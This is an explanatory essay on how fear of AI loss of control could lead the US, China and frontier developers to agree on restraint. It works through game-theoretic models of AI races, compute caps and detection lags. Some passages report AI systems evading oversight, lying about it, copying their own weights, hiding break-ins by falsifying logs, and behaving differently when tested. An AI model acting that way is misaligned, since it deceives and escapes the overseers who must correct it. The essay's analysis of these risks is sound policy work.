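# When fear of losing control of AI leads rival states and developers to agree

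## Who would have to agree, on what, and what counts as success

Agreements on the control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are commitments among governments, or the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, to warn of accidents, test systems before release, follow common rules or hold back development. Few such commitments bind rivals as of November 2026. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Researchers have proposed going much further, as far as a worldwide ban on building systems far more intelligent than people. The parties compete for money and military advantage, and each has reason to suspect that the others would use a pause to get ahead. They also share a danger, because a system that escapes human control could harm the country that built it as easily as any other.

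### Frontier developers and loss of control

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, models that can write, program and plan across many kinds of task. Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "most capable", and California's is based on compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in operations or chips. The state's 2025 transparency law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies the term to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. But compute is only loosely related to capability. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a twenty-fifth of California's threshold, yet Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) class it as near the frontier of its day in *An International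 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Other definitions are wider or narrower. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term for severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, on the grounds that even a chatbot that gets round a guardrail has technically gone beyond its limits.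 According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people may also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared a range of definitions of loss of control and found them too diverse to yield a common one. This is a practical problem for an agreement, because two governments could promise to report any "loss of control" and then disagree about whether that includes an AI agent that broke out of a test but was shut down by engineers the same week.

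The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that must all hold before the severe scenarios can happen. The system must have capabilities that could defeat human oversight, such as acting alone for long periods or hiding what it does. It must have a propensity to use them against its makers' intentions, either because training gave it the wrong goal or because somebody told it to. And people must have deployed it with the access and permissions to do harm, such as control over cloud computing accounts. An agreement can address any of these. A ceiling on training targets capabilities, shared tests look for harmful propensities, and deployment rules limit access.

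Misuse differs from loss of control because the system does what a person wants, and the person wants harm. War between states is also different, because people on each side choose the ends, however much AI speeds up the fighting. SB 53 makes similar distinctions. The separate sources of catastrophic risk it lists include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading the control of its developer or user. These categories can overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct a system to undermine control.

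The distinction matters because the fears push governments in different directions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) separates three dangers of a race between the United States and China: a rival may build superintelligence first, the race may set off a war, or humans may lose control of the resulting system. A government that fears a rival's weapon has a reason to arm, but one that fears the rival will lose control of its own system has a reason to help it keep control. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent for such help, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

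### Whose consent matters

The United States and China would have to agree first, because most frontier development happens there. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at around seven months. These figures are rough, but they explain why nearly every proposal starts with these two governments and few include only them.

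The few leading developers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. A government can bind them by law, but it depends on them for most of what it knows about their models, and they help shape what it wants. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of a race to superintelligence with China was built and promoted almost entirely by American-linked actors, and add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

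Chip suppliers matter because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs many of these chips, and Taiwan makes a large share of all advanced chips. This narrow supply chain lets governments count chips at the source, which is the basis of the monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose. It also gives the supplying firms and countries bargaining power, and the sellers have an interest in keeping export rules loose.

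States that could host data centres would also have to agree. The fastest frontier facility was built in around four months, according to figures Finke takes from the research group Epoch AI, so a country outside the agreement could become a site for frontier training within a year if it obtained the chips. Other states matter more for legitimacy than for hardware. Bengio and colleagues worked with an advisory panel to which 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative. Such a panel can't make the United States or China comply, but it can offer an account of the danger that neither wrote alone. Proposals differ over how much say these states should have. Finke assumes that the NATO members and China sign together. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of the United States and China and add members later, because a small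 council can change the rules faster.

### Kinds of agreement, from weakest to strongest

An incident channel is a direct line by which one government warns another of a serious AI incident. The one that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 does not limit what either country can build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for its use. The White House now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, whereas the Chinese text uses "AI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts side by side. Here, as in the research literature, superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

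Shared testing practice goes a step further, with the parties comparing how they examine a model before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November 2026 that he expected such an exchange with China. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes the same plan.

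Common safety standards would hold every party to the same requirements. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a version in 2023, which Rendall and colleagues count among the proposals to regulate superintelligence through an international agency. California's law falls short of this even within the state, because each large developer writes its own safety framework and only has to explain how it takes national and international standards into account.

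Limits on the pace of development are the first kind of agreement to directly restrict speed. Pacing means developing AI capabilities only as fast as safety work advances, whereas racing means developing them as fast as possible regardless of the state of safety work. Finke describes a pacing agreement in which the parties cap the compute anyone may use to train a model and raise the cap in stages as they meet agreed conditions.

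A ban on superintelligence is the strongest kind of agreement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities, because someone could otherwise hide a forbidden project in an ordinary computing cluster. Finke takes his cap from this proposal, so a limit on pace and a ban may both rely on a cap on training compute. They differ in how low the parties set the cap and what must happen before they raise it.

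### Four steps of success

Success comes in four steps: talks open, the parties agree on a text, they comply with it, and the danger falls. People who call an agreement a success often mean only one of these.

Talks can open without producing an agreement. American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 hoping to set up an emergency channel on AI, but the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In November 2024 the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That accord passes the second step, but both sides could honour it fully and still train ever more powerful systems for every other purpose.

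A text can also fail at the third step, when a party finds that it gains more than it loses by breaching it. Finke assumes that no signatory to a compute cap could switch off another's chips, and concludes that a state's main reason to comply would then be to protect its reputation. How much that matters to a state depends on what it still hopes to get from the other signatories.

It is easier to overlook that developers can comply fully with an agreement without reducing the danger. Under a cap on training compute, better algorithms and data may make each permitted model stronger than the last, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. A country outside the agreement may also catch up in the meantime. It is also hard to tell whether the danger has fallen. Finke points out that a condition that tracks the real level of risk is usually hard to verify, whereas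 one that everybody can verify, such as a calendar date, may be a poor measure of the risk. The danger could even fall without an agreement if one country found a way to keep its systems under control and gave the method away.

### Two dilemmas

Suppose two rivals, A and B, must each choose between holding back and racing. The rivals may be governments or companies. The tables below show how each rival ranks the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

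In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting, which here means racing, whatever the other does, so both defect and both lose.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer to hold back and get 3. Promises do not help, because A would race even if it were certain that B meant to keep its word. The payoffs have to change, for instance through a penalty that makes racing worse for each side than holding back.

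A trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, is a game in which each side prefers joint restraint but will defect if it expects the other to.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the order of the two best outcomes has changed: A now prefers joint restraint to racing alone, perhaps because it fears losing control of whatever it would build alone. The game has two stable results. If both hold back, neither wants to switch, and the same is true if both race. A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If the ranks count as real values and A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is worth more when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation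 puts racing one point ahead at every value of *p*.

Rivals' behaviour alone does not show whether they are in a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has indicated that he takes part because superintelligence would come even without him. Someone in a trust dilemma who had given up on the others would say this, but so might someone in a prisoner's dilemma who wanted a respectable reason for taking part. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but they expect it may feel compelled to if American talk of a race takes hold. In that case, cooperation in a trust dilemma would fail only because of what the rivals believed about each other. If Rendall and colleagues have misjudged what China wants, reassurance would achieve much less.

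### What makes the fear credible in late 2026

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that AI systems could not operate autonomously for sustained periods and posed no immediate risk of loss of control. But it did record many of the behaviours that could contribute to such a loss in laboratory tests. Models had switched off simulated oversight and then given false accounts of doing so, and in one study a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to a new server.

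Parts of that judgement were soon out of date. By May, Anthropic's model Mythos had alarmed both Washington and Beijing, the Los Angeles Times reported, chiefly because it could break into computer systems, which is as much a fear of misuse as of lost control. A case later in the year was closer to lost control. Nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia afterwards said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

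None of this meets the strict definition, under which control must be extremely costly or impossible to regain. But governments now have actual break-ins to consider, including one into a state's own systems, whereas in 2024 they had mostly arguments. Rendall and colleagues, citing OpenAI's 2026 documentation for GPT-6 Astra among other sources, write that frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour. Two governments comparing test results would have to allow for that before either could be reassured by the other's.

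## How a shared danger changes the incentive to race

Fear of losing control can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Suppose the ranks in the earlier prisoner's dilemma are actual payoffs, and that whenever either side races, there is a probability *p* that AI escapes control and leaves both with nothing. Joint restraint is still worth 3, because nobody builds the dangerous system. The expected value of every other outcome is its original value multiplied by 1 − *p*. This applies even to holding back alone, since a rival's escaped system would harm both sides.

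| Outcome for one side | No danger | *p* = 20% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone | 4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Holding back alone | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With a 20% chance of catastrophe, racing alone is still the best outcome, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Above 25%, racing alone is worth less than joint restraint, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. But the last two rows stay in the same order because the danger reduces both payoffs by the same proportion, so a side that is sure its rival will race still does better by racing too.

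### The race on its advocates' own terms

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. They borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, letting the first state to build it overpower any state without it. This would take a sudden jump in military capability and a way to defeat nuclear deterrence, because rivals would have time to match a gradual improvement or attack the project. The second assumption is that states understand this and put their own survival first. They race because they fear domination, not because they want to expand. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions and only examine what follows if both are true.

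An AI system that could defeat any superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that country's survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI could give a country such a decisive advantage, loss of control would also be more likely. The winning system would have to outclass rival AI systems as well as armies, which suggests that its capabilities would grow extremely fast, perhaps because AI had begun to automate AI research. Control methods that worked on one generation might fail on the next, and engineers would have little time to replace them. Competition would also draw resources away from control research.

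They also warn that a nuclear-armed rival that foresaw the advantage might attack American data centres before the project finished. Whoever controlled a superintelligence would also have enough power to overthrow democracy at home, though the leaders who expected to hold that power might not count this as a loss.

The argument is weakest on the size of the risk. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they conclude that the advocates' assumptions make it highly probable. Their reasoning supports only the claim that a sudden jump is more dangerous than gradual progress. In the table above, raising the risk from 5% to 20% would leave the prisoner's dilemma in place.

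### Which payoff has to change

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with payoffs that an advocate of racing might accept and revises them three times to reach a trust dilemma. The paper uses the numbers only to rank the outcomes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
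|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Add the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Doubt the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Racing never does worse |
| Add the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Trust dilemma |

The first revision covers several separate catastrophes, including AI takeover, misuse and preventive war. It also reflects how speed affects safety research. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

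The second revision lowers the value of winning the race. A small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and a large lead is hard to keep when rivals can steal a model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. A leader that loses control of its AI has no advantage to use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The last revision raises the value of joint restraint, on the grounds that cooperation can reduce the risks and ease military tension.

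In these tables, the danger of a race lowers the already bad payoff when both sides race but leaves the payoff for racing alone unchanged, so it does not change the game by itself. Whether fear could reduce the temptation to race alone depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from haste, a country whose rival is holding back can slow down before the most dangerous steps and still finish first, so the temptation hardly changes. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence at any realistic speed, a country that races alone faces the danger too. A government that trusts its own engineers will tend to believe that the danger comes mainly from haste, and it could then agree that a race is dangerous and still want to race alone.

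### How much danger is enough

To find out how much danger is enough, the payoffs need sizes as well as an order. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, supply a simple model. These guarantees are a proposed technology in which a secure processor attached to an AI chip proves what the chip has done or blocks forbidden uses. But the model fits any agreement between two parties that can cheat in secret. Once one side discovers a breach, it abandons the agreement too, and both race. The model has four parameters:

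- the value of continued cooperation, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1
- the value of winning a race, *W*, measured against cooperation
- the probability *p* that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides
- the probability *w* that the first side to cheat wins the race

Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. A cheater's expected value is therefore *W* × (1 − *p*) × *w*, and complying is the better choice when this is less than 1. The value of *w* depends heavily on the detection lag, the time between a breach and the moment the other side sees it. It is close to one half if the other side notices at once, and much higher if the cheater can build a long lead in secret.

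Aarne and Petrie also give a shortcut that does not follow from this condition. They state that if *p* is greater than 1/*W*, complying is the better choice whatever the value of *w*. The correct threshold is 1 − 1/*W*, which comes from setting *w* to 1, the best a cheater could hope for. The two thresholds are equal only when *W* is 2. When *W* is 4, the published rule counts an agreement as stable at *p* = 0.3, although a cheater who was sure to win would expect 2.8, nearly three times the value of complying. When *W* is 1.5, the rule requires a 67% chance of catastrophe, although 33% would be enough. The main condition is sound, and the rest of the example uses it.

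Suppose winning is worth 2 and complying is worth 1. The expected value of cheating is then 2*w*(1 − *p*). If the first cheater has an 80% chance of winning (*w* = 0.8), complying is worth more than cheating only when *p* is above 0.375. A government that has never seen an AI catastrophe would probably find it hard to believe the risk is that high.

Rivals may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one side puts *p* at 0.5 and the other at 0.2. With *w* at 0.8, the more fearful side expects 0.8 from cheating and complies. The less fearful side expects 1.28 and cheats, so the agreement fails even though both believe that racing could be catastrophic. If faster detection cuts *w* to 0.6, the less fearful side expects only 0.96 from cheating and also complies. Its estimate of the danger hasn't changed, so reducing the reward for cheating can make up for a lack of fear. If cheating brought no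 head start, so that *w* was 0.5, any danger above zero would be enough to make a side comply in this example.

Aarne and Petrie's own example is more hopeful. They assume that *W* is at most 1.5 and *p* is at least 0.1, which makes complying the better choice as long as *w* is below 0.74. For *p*, they draw on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They use a higher figure because a race without coordination should be more dangerous than AI development in general.

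Their figure for *W* has less support. They present it as a middle course between states that value resources in proportion to the amount, for which *W* could be anywhere from 2 to 10, and states that care little for gains beyond what they have. The choice greatly affects the result. With *p* still at 0.1 and *W* at 3, a state does better by complying only if *w* is below 0.37, so it would cheat even if its rival noticed at once.

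The model also treats defeat as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit this is unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Correcting this could raise or lower the threshold for *p*, depending on which of the two values is wrong. If defeat is worth 0.5 rather than 0, losing is less frightening, and the threshold at *w* = 0.8 rises from 0.375 to about 0.41. If defeat is worth 0 but catastrophe is worth −1, the threshold falls to about 0.23.

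### States that want to be ahead

Some governments may care more about their power relative to rivals than about their own safety. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival first, so their argument does not address this possibility. American rhetoric gives some reason to take it seriously, such as Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote.

In Aarne and Petrie's model, a state that wants superiority for its own sake has a high *W*. With *w* at 0.6, a state that values winning at 2 complies once *p*, the danger, passes 17%, while one that values it at 5 complies only once *p* passes 67%. The objection therefore means that more fear is needed, but fear still matters because a country destroyed by AI has no power over anyone. However, few governments are likely to put the danger anywhere near 67%.

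A shared danger would be less likely to deter a state that judged every outcome purely by its relative position. Such a state might prefer shared ruin to defeat, because ruin would leave its rival no stronger than itself. Katzke and Futerman partly adopt this view, since a state in their model rates being at an enemy's mercy as bad as human extinction. They contrast it with the view of the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere and said that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Game theory cannot determine which of these views a president or general secretary would take.

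Convincing leaders that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful gives them more reason both to want it and to fear it, so *W* and *p* may rise together. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to attack a rival's project but also less likely to worry about uncontrolled AI. If these policymakers became convinced of its military value before its danger, their incentive to race would grow.

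### A rival that will race anyway

A state that expects its rival to race may decide that it will face the danger whatever it does. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to finish a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it waits, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds because waiting is riskier. Even if it put the risk of losing control of its own system at 20%, it would only be indifferent. At the original 10% risk, an agreement that cut the chance of China building a superintelligence below 10% would lead the United States to wait.

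Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever it does. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state which races makes its rival more likely to follow. As evidence that no full race was under way in 2025, they cite low government investment in frontier systems, the continued movement of researchers between leading companies and countries, and the many frontier models whose weights anyone could download. This is a good reply to people who call a race inevitable, but it is less reassuring to a government that has intelligence of a rival's secret project, because it is too late to avoid provoking one.

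Such a government might still hold back if joining the race would add enough to the danger, for instance by leaving neither side time for safety work, but the added danger would have to be large. In the first table, when a lone racer brings a 50% chance of catastrophe, its rival gets 0.5 by holding back. The rival would get more by racing too, unless that raised the chance of catastrophe above 75%.

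### Two stable outcomes

Joint racing remains stable even in a trust dilemma, and the payoffs determine how confident each side must be in the other before it holds back. Katzke and Futerman's example gives each side 10 if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table produces this game only if one reads the column player's payoff first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

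In Aarne and Petrie's model, whether a side should comply with an agreement depends on how confident it is that the other will. Suppose winning is worth 2, *p* is 0.5, and two sides that start racing together are equally likely to win. If the first to cheat has an 80% chance of winning, each side needs to be more than 60% confident that the other will comply. If faster detection cuts the cheater's chance to 60%, the necessary confidence drops to 20%. Earlier detection makes cheating less attractive and reduces how much a side loses by complying when the other cheats.

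Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states could establish trust just by showing each other that they are rational, but a rational state that expects its rival to race will race too. Each side needs either evidence of what the other will do or a conditional commitment, which is a promise to hold back that binds only if the other does the same. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any promise between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake, so states would have to rely mostly on verification. These models also reduce the contest to one or two choices and leave out the chance for rivals to slow down together over time.

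### What players did in simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes how people behaved in 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that simulates an AI race, between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually represented the United States, China and a leading technology company from each country. Each turn, the teams chose policies and divided their AI research effort, and they could keep either secret. A team that built the most advanced AI rolled dice to determine whether it was safe, with odds that depended partly on earlier safety research. On the final turn, several teams often deployed such systems at once, and a single unsafe system was enough to cause a bad outcome for everyone.

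Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. After some agreements, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply or defect, and told it how easy defection would be, given the teams' effort on verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defected. Talks that began late in a game tended to fail or produce hurried agreements that soon broke down. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and then agreed on strong verification.

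No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. The players must have known about the danger, since at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and many players came from circles concerned with AI risk. Their behaviour fits the trust dilemma's bad outcome, but it fits a prisoner's dilemma equally well, because the game had formal victory conditions and a player who lost the final roll of the dice suffered no harm, whereas a real head of government would have more to lose.

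The evidence has other limits. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the outcomes of many of the players' moves, and then co-wrote the paper from their own recollections. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and their impressions are not independent because they regularly compared notes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that defections were "common" but not how many agreements held. They also did not systematically vary the odds of catastrophe between games, which would have tested whether players became more willing to hold back as the danger grew.

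## When rivals can slow down together over time

Real developers can adjust their pace month by month in response to each other. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this kind of contest between two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They wrote it after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and they ask when profit alone would lead rivals to a safe pace without government force.

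At every moment, each firm picks a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Once it exceeds that level, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing here means developing at speed *g* while keeping capability equal to the safety level.

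Four other quantities matter:

- α (alpha) is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits.
- β (beta) is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. It is smaller than α, so both firms earn more when they advance together.
- *r* is the discount rate, which is low for a patient firm and high for one that cares mostly about profits soon.
- The hazard is the rate at which disaster arrives once capability has passed safety. A hazard of 0.7 means about a 50% chance of disaster within one unit of time.

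The hazard may grow as capability pulls further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use an effective hazard, the constant hazard at which an endless race starting from the safety line would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, changing hazard. If the actual hazard is constant, the effective hazard equals it.

### Two cutoffs

The main theorem concerns strategies that depend only on where the two firms and safety currently stand. A pair of such strategies is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by departing from its own, whatever the current positions. There are two cutoffs:

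- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and firms that are level on the safety line cannot keep pacing forever.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and a strategy of always racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and a constant hazard, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. Pacing forever is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), or 0.4, times a firm's current rate of profit. Racing forever is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + hazard), or 1/(2 + hazard), times that rate.

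| Hazard | Chance of disaster in one time unit of racing | Both race | Both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26% | 0.435 | 0.4 | Racing |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.370 | 0.4 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 70% | 0.313 | 0.4 | Pacing |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing racing together with pacing together. Profits grow at a rate of 1 when both firms race and 0.5 when both pace, so racing adds 0.5 to growth and is worth the danger only if the hazard is below 0.5. At a hazard of 0.3, a firm that starts level with its rival on the safety line and races gets at least 0.435 whatever the rival does. Pacing is worth only 0.4, so no threat of retaliation could hold the firm to it.

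The upper cutoff applies to a firm that is ahead, on the safety line, and whose rival will race regardless. The rival's progress reduces the firm's profits at the same rate whether or not the firm slows down, so β does not affect the comparison. Slowing from speed 1 to speed 0.5 reduces the firm's growth by 1.0 and spares it the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. At 0.7 it would rather race, and at 1.2 it would rather slow down. The distance between the cutoffs, (1 − *g*)β, reflects the harm each firm's racing does to the other, which only joint restraint removes.

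Between the cutoffs, the firms face a trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the same values of α, β, *r* and *g* and an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is on the safety line and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader paces while the rival catches up, and the rival then joins it in pacing, the leader's position is worth about 0.370. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety and ends with 0.3396. Racing from the start would have given it 0.3448. Pacing therefore raises the leader's value by about 0.025 if the rival joins in and lowers it by about 0.005 if the rival doesn't, so the leader should pace if it thinks the chance of the rival joining in is above about 17%.

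A high hazard does less to rule out racing than the upper cutoff suggests. When two firms are level and one races, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the racer alone determines how far capability exceeds safety. Always racing fails above the cutoff only because a firm that found itself ahead would want to slow down. The theorem covers only this strategy, so other equilibria in which the firms take risks may still exist.

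### Why a leader may refuse to wait

The pacing strategy leads to pacing only from some starting points. If capability is already above safety, a pause leaves the existing systems in place, and they stay dangerous until safety catches up, so the firms give up growth while still facing the hazard. The prospect of permanent safe profits makes this worthwhile if safety is only slightly behind, but if it is far behind, the firms would rather keep growing and take the risk.

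In the worked example, two evenly matched firms facing a hazard of 0.7 would pause only if capability exceeded safety by no more than about 0.035, which means a pause of at most 0.07 time units. At a hazard of 1.2, the limit rises to about 0.093, so the firms are willing to wait longer when the technology is more dangerous, but not indefinitely. An agreement to pace development is therefore easier to keep if it starts before capability far exceeds safety.

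A large lead causes a similar problem. A leader exactly on the safety line faces no danger from pacing, but at a hazard of 0.7 it will let its rival catch up only if the rival is less than about 0.1 behind. With a bigger lead, it races, because the profits it would give up by waiting outweigh the safety it would gain. At a hazard of 1.2, it would wait however far behind the rival was, because racing is then worse than pacing even against a rival that never stops.

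### Faster safety research and more patience

Faster safety progress favours pacing, mainly because firms that keep to the safety line then give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.3, which previously allowed only racing, now also allows pacing, and a hazard of 0.7, which was between the cutoffs, is now above both. Faster safety progress also makes racing somewhat less dangerous, since capability pulls ahead of safety more slowly, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that this never outweighs the first effect under their assumptions about the hazard.

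Even very fast safety research may not prevent a race. When the hazard grows in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, racing can remain an equilibrium as *g* approaches 1. The small gap that opens in such a race carries little danger, so the firms have less reason to avoid racing.

Patience matters because the worst dangers of a race may come late, and a firm with a low discount rate *r* gives them more weight. If the hazard is constant, the cutoffs do not depend on *r*. Patience can still help in that case if the firms cannot see each other's work immediately, because a patient cheater cares more about the long race that follows once its cheating is discovered.

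### The cost of hidden models

Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals see their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed detection lag, *L*, between developing a model and deploying it. Each firm paces until it sees that the other has broken away, then races. A cheater can therefore race for *L* units of time before its rival responds, gaining a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* that it keeps for the rest of the race.

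With the numbers of the worked example, and *h* for the hazard, the value of cheating is

(1 − e^(−*aL*))/*a* + e^(−*aL*)/*b*, where *a* = 1.5 + *h* and *b* = 2 + *h*.

The left-hand term is the profit the cheater makes while its rival is still pacing. The right-hand term is the profit after the rival starts to race. The longest lag that sustains pacing is the one that makes cheating worth exactly as much as pacing, which is 0.4. Rearranging gives

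e^(−*aL*) = (1/*a* − 0.4)/(1/*a* − 1/*b*).

- At a hazard of 0.7, *a* is 2.2 and *b* is 2.7. The right-hand side is (0.4545 − 0.4)/(0.4545 − 0.3704), or 0.648, so *L* = −ln(0.648)/2.2, about 0.20.
- At a hazard of 0.9, *a* is 2.4 and *b* is 2.9. The right-hand side is (0.4167 − 0.4)/(0.4167 − 0.3448), or 0.232, so *L* = −ln(0.232)/2.4, about 0.61.

These are model units, not years. If one unit were a year, a discount rate of 3 would mean the firm values a dollar of next year's profit at about five cents today. Comparing the two results is more useful than looking at either number alone. Raising the hazard by less than a third triples the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained. Greater patience also lengthens it. At a hazard of 0.7, lowering the discount rate *r* to 2 raises the longest lag from 0.20 to about 0.32.

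Below a hazard of 0.5, pacing fails no matter how short the lag is. At 1.0 or above, it holds at any lag, because breaking away from a pacing rival would expose the cheater to more danger than the extra growth is worth. Transparency therefore matters only at intermediate hazards. But in Aarne and Petrie's one-shot example, fast enough detection could make up for almost any lack of fear. The results differ because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing together raises both firms' profits, so neither wants restraint unless the danger is great enough.

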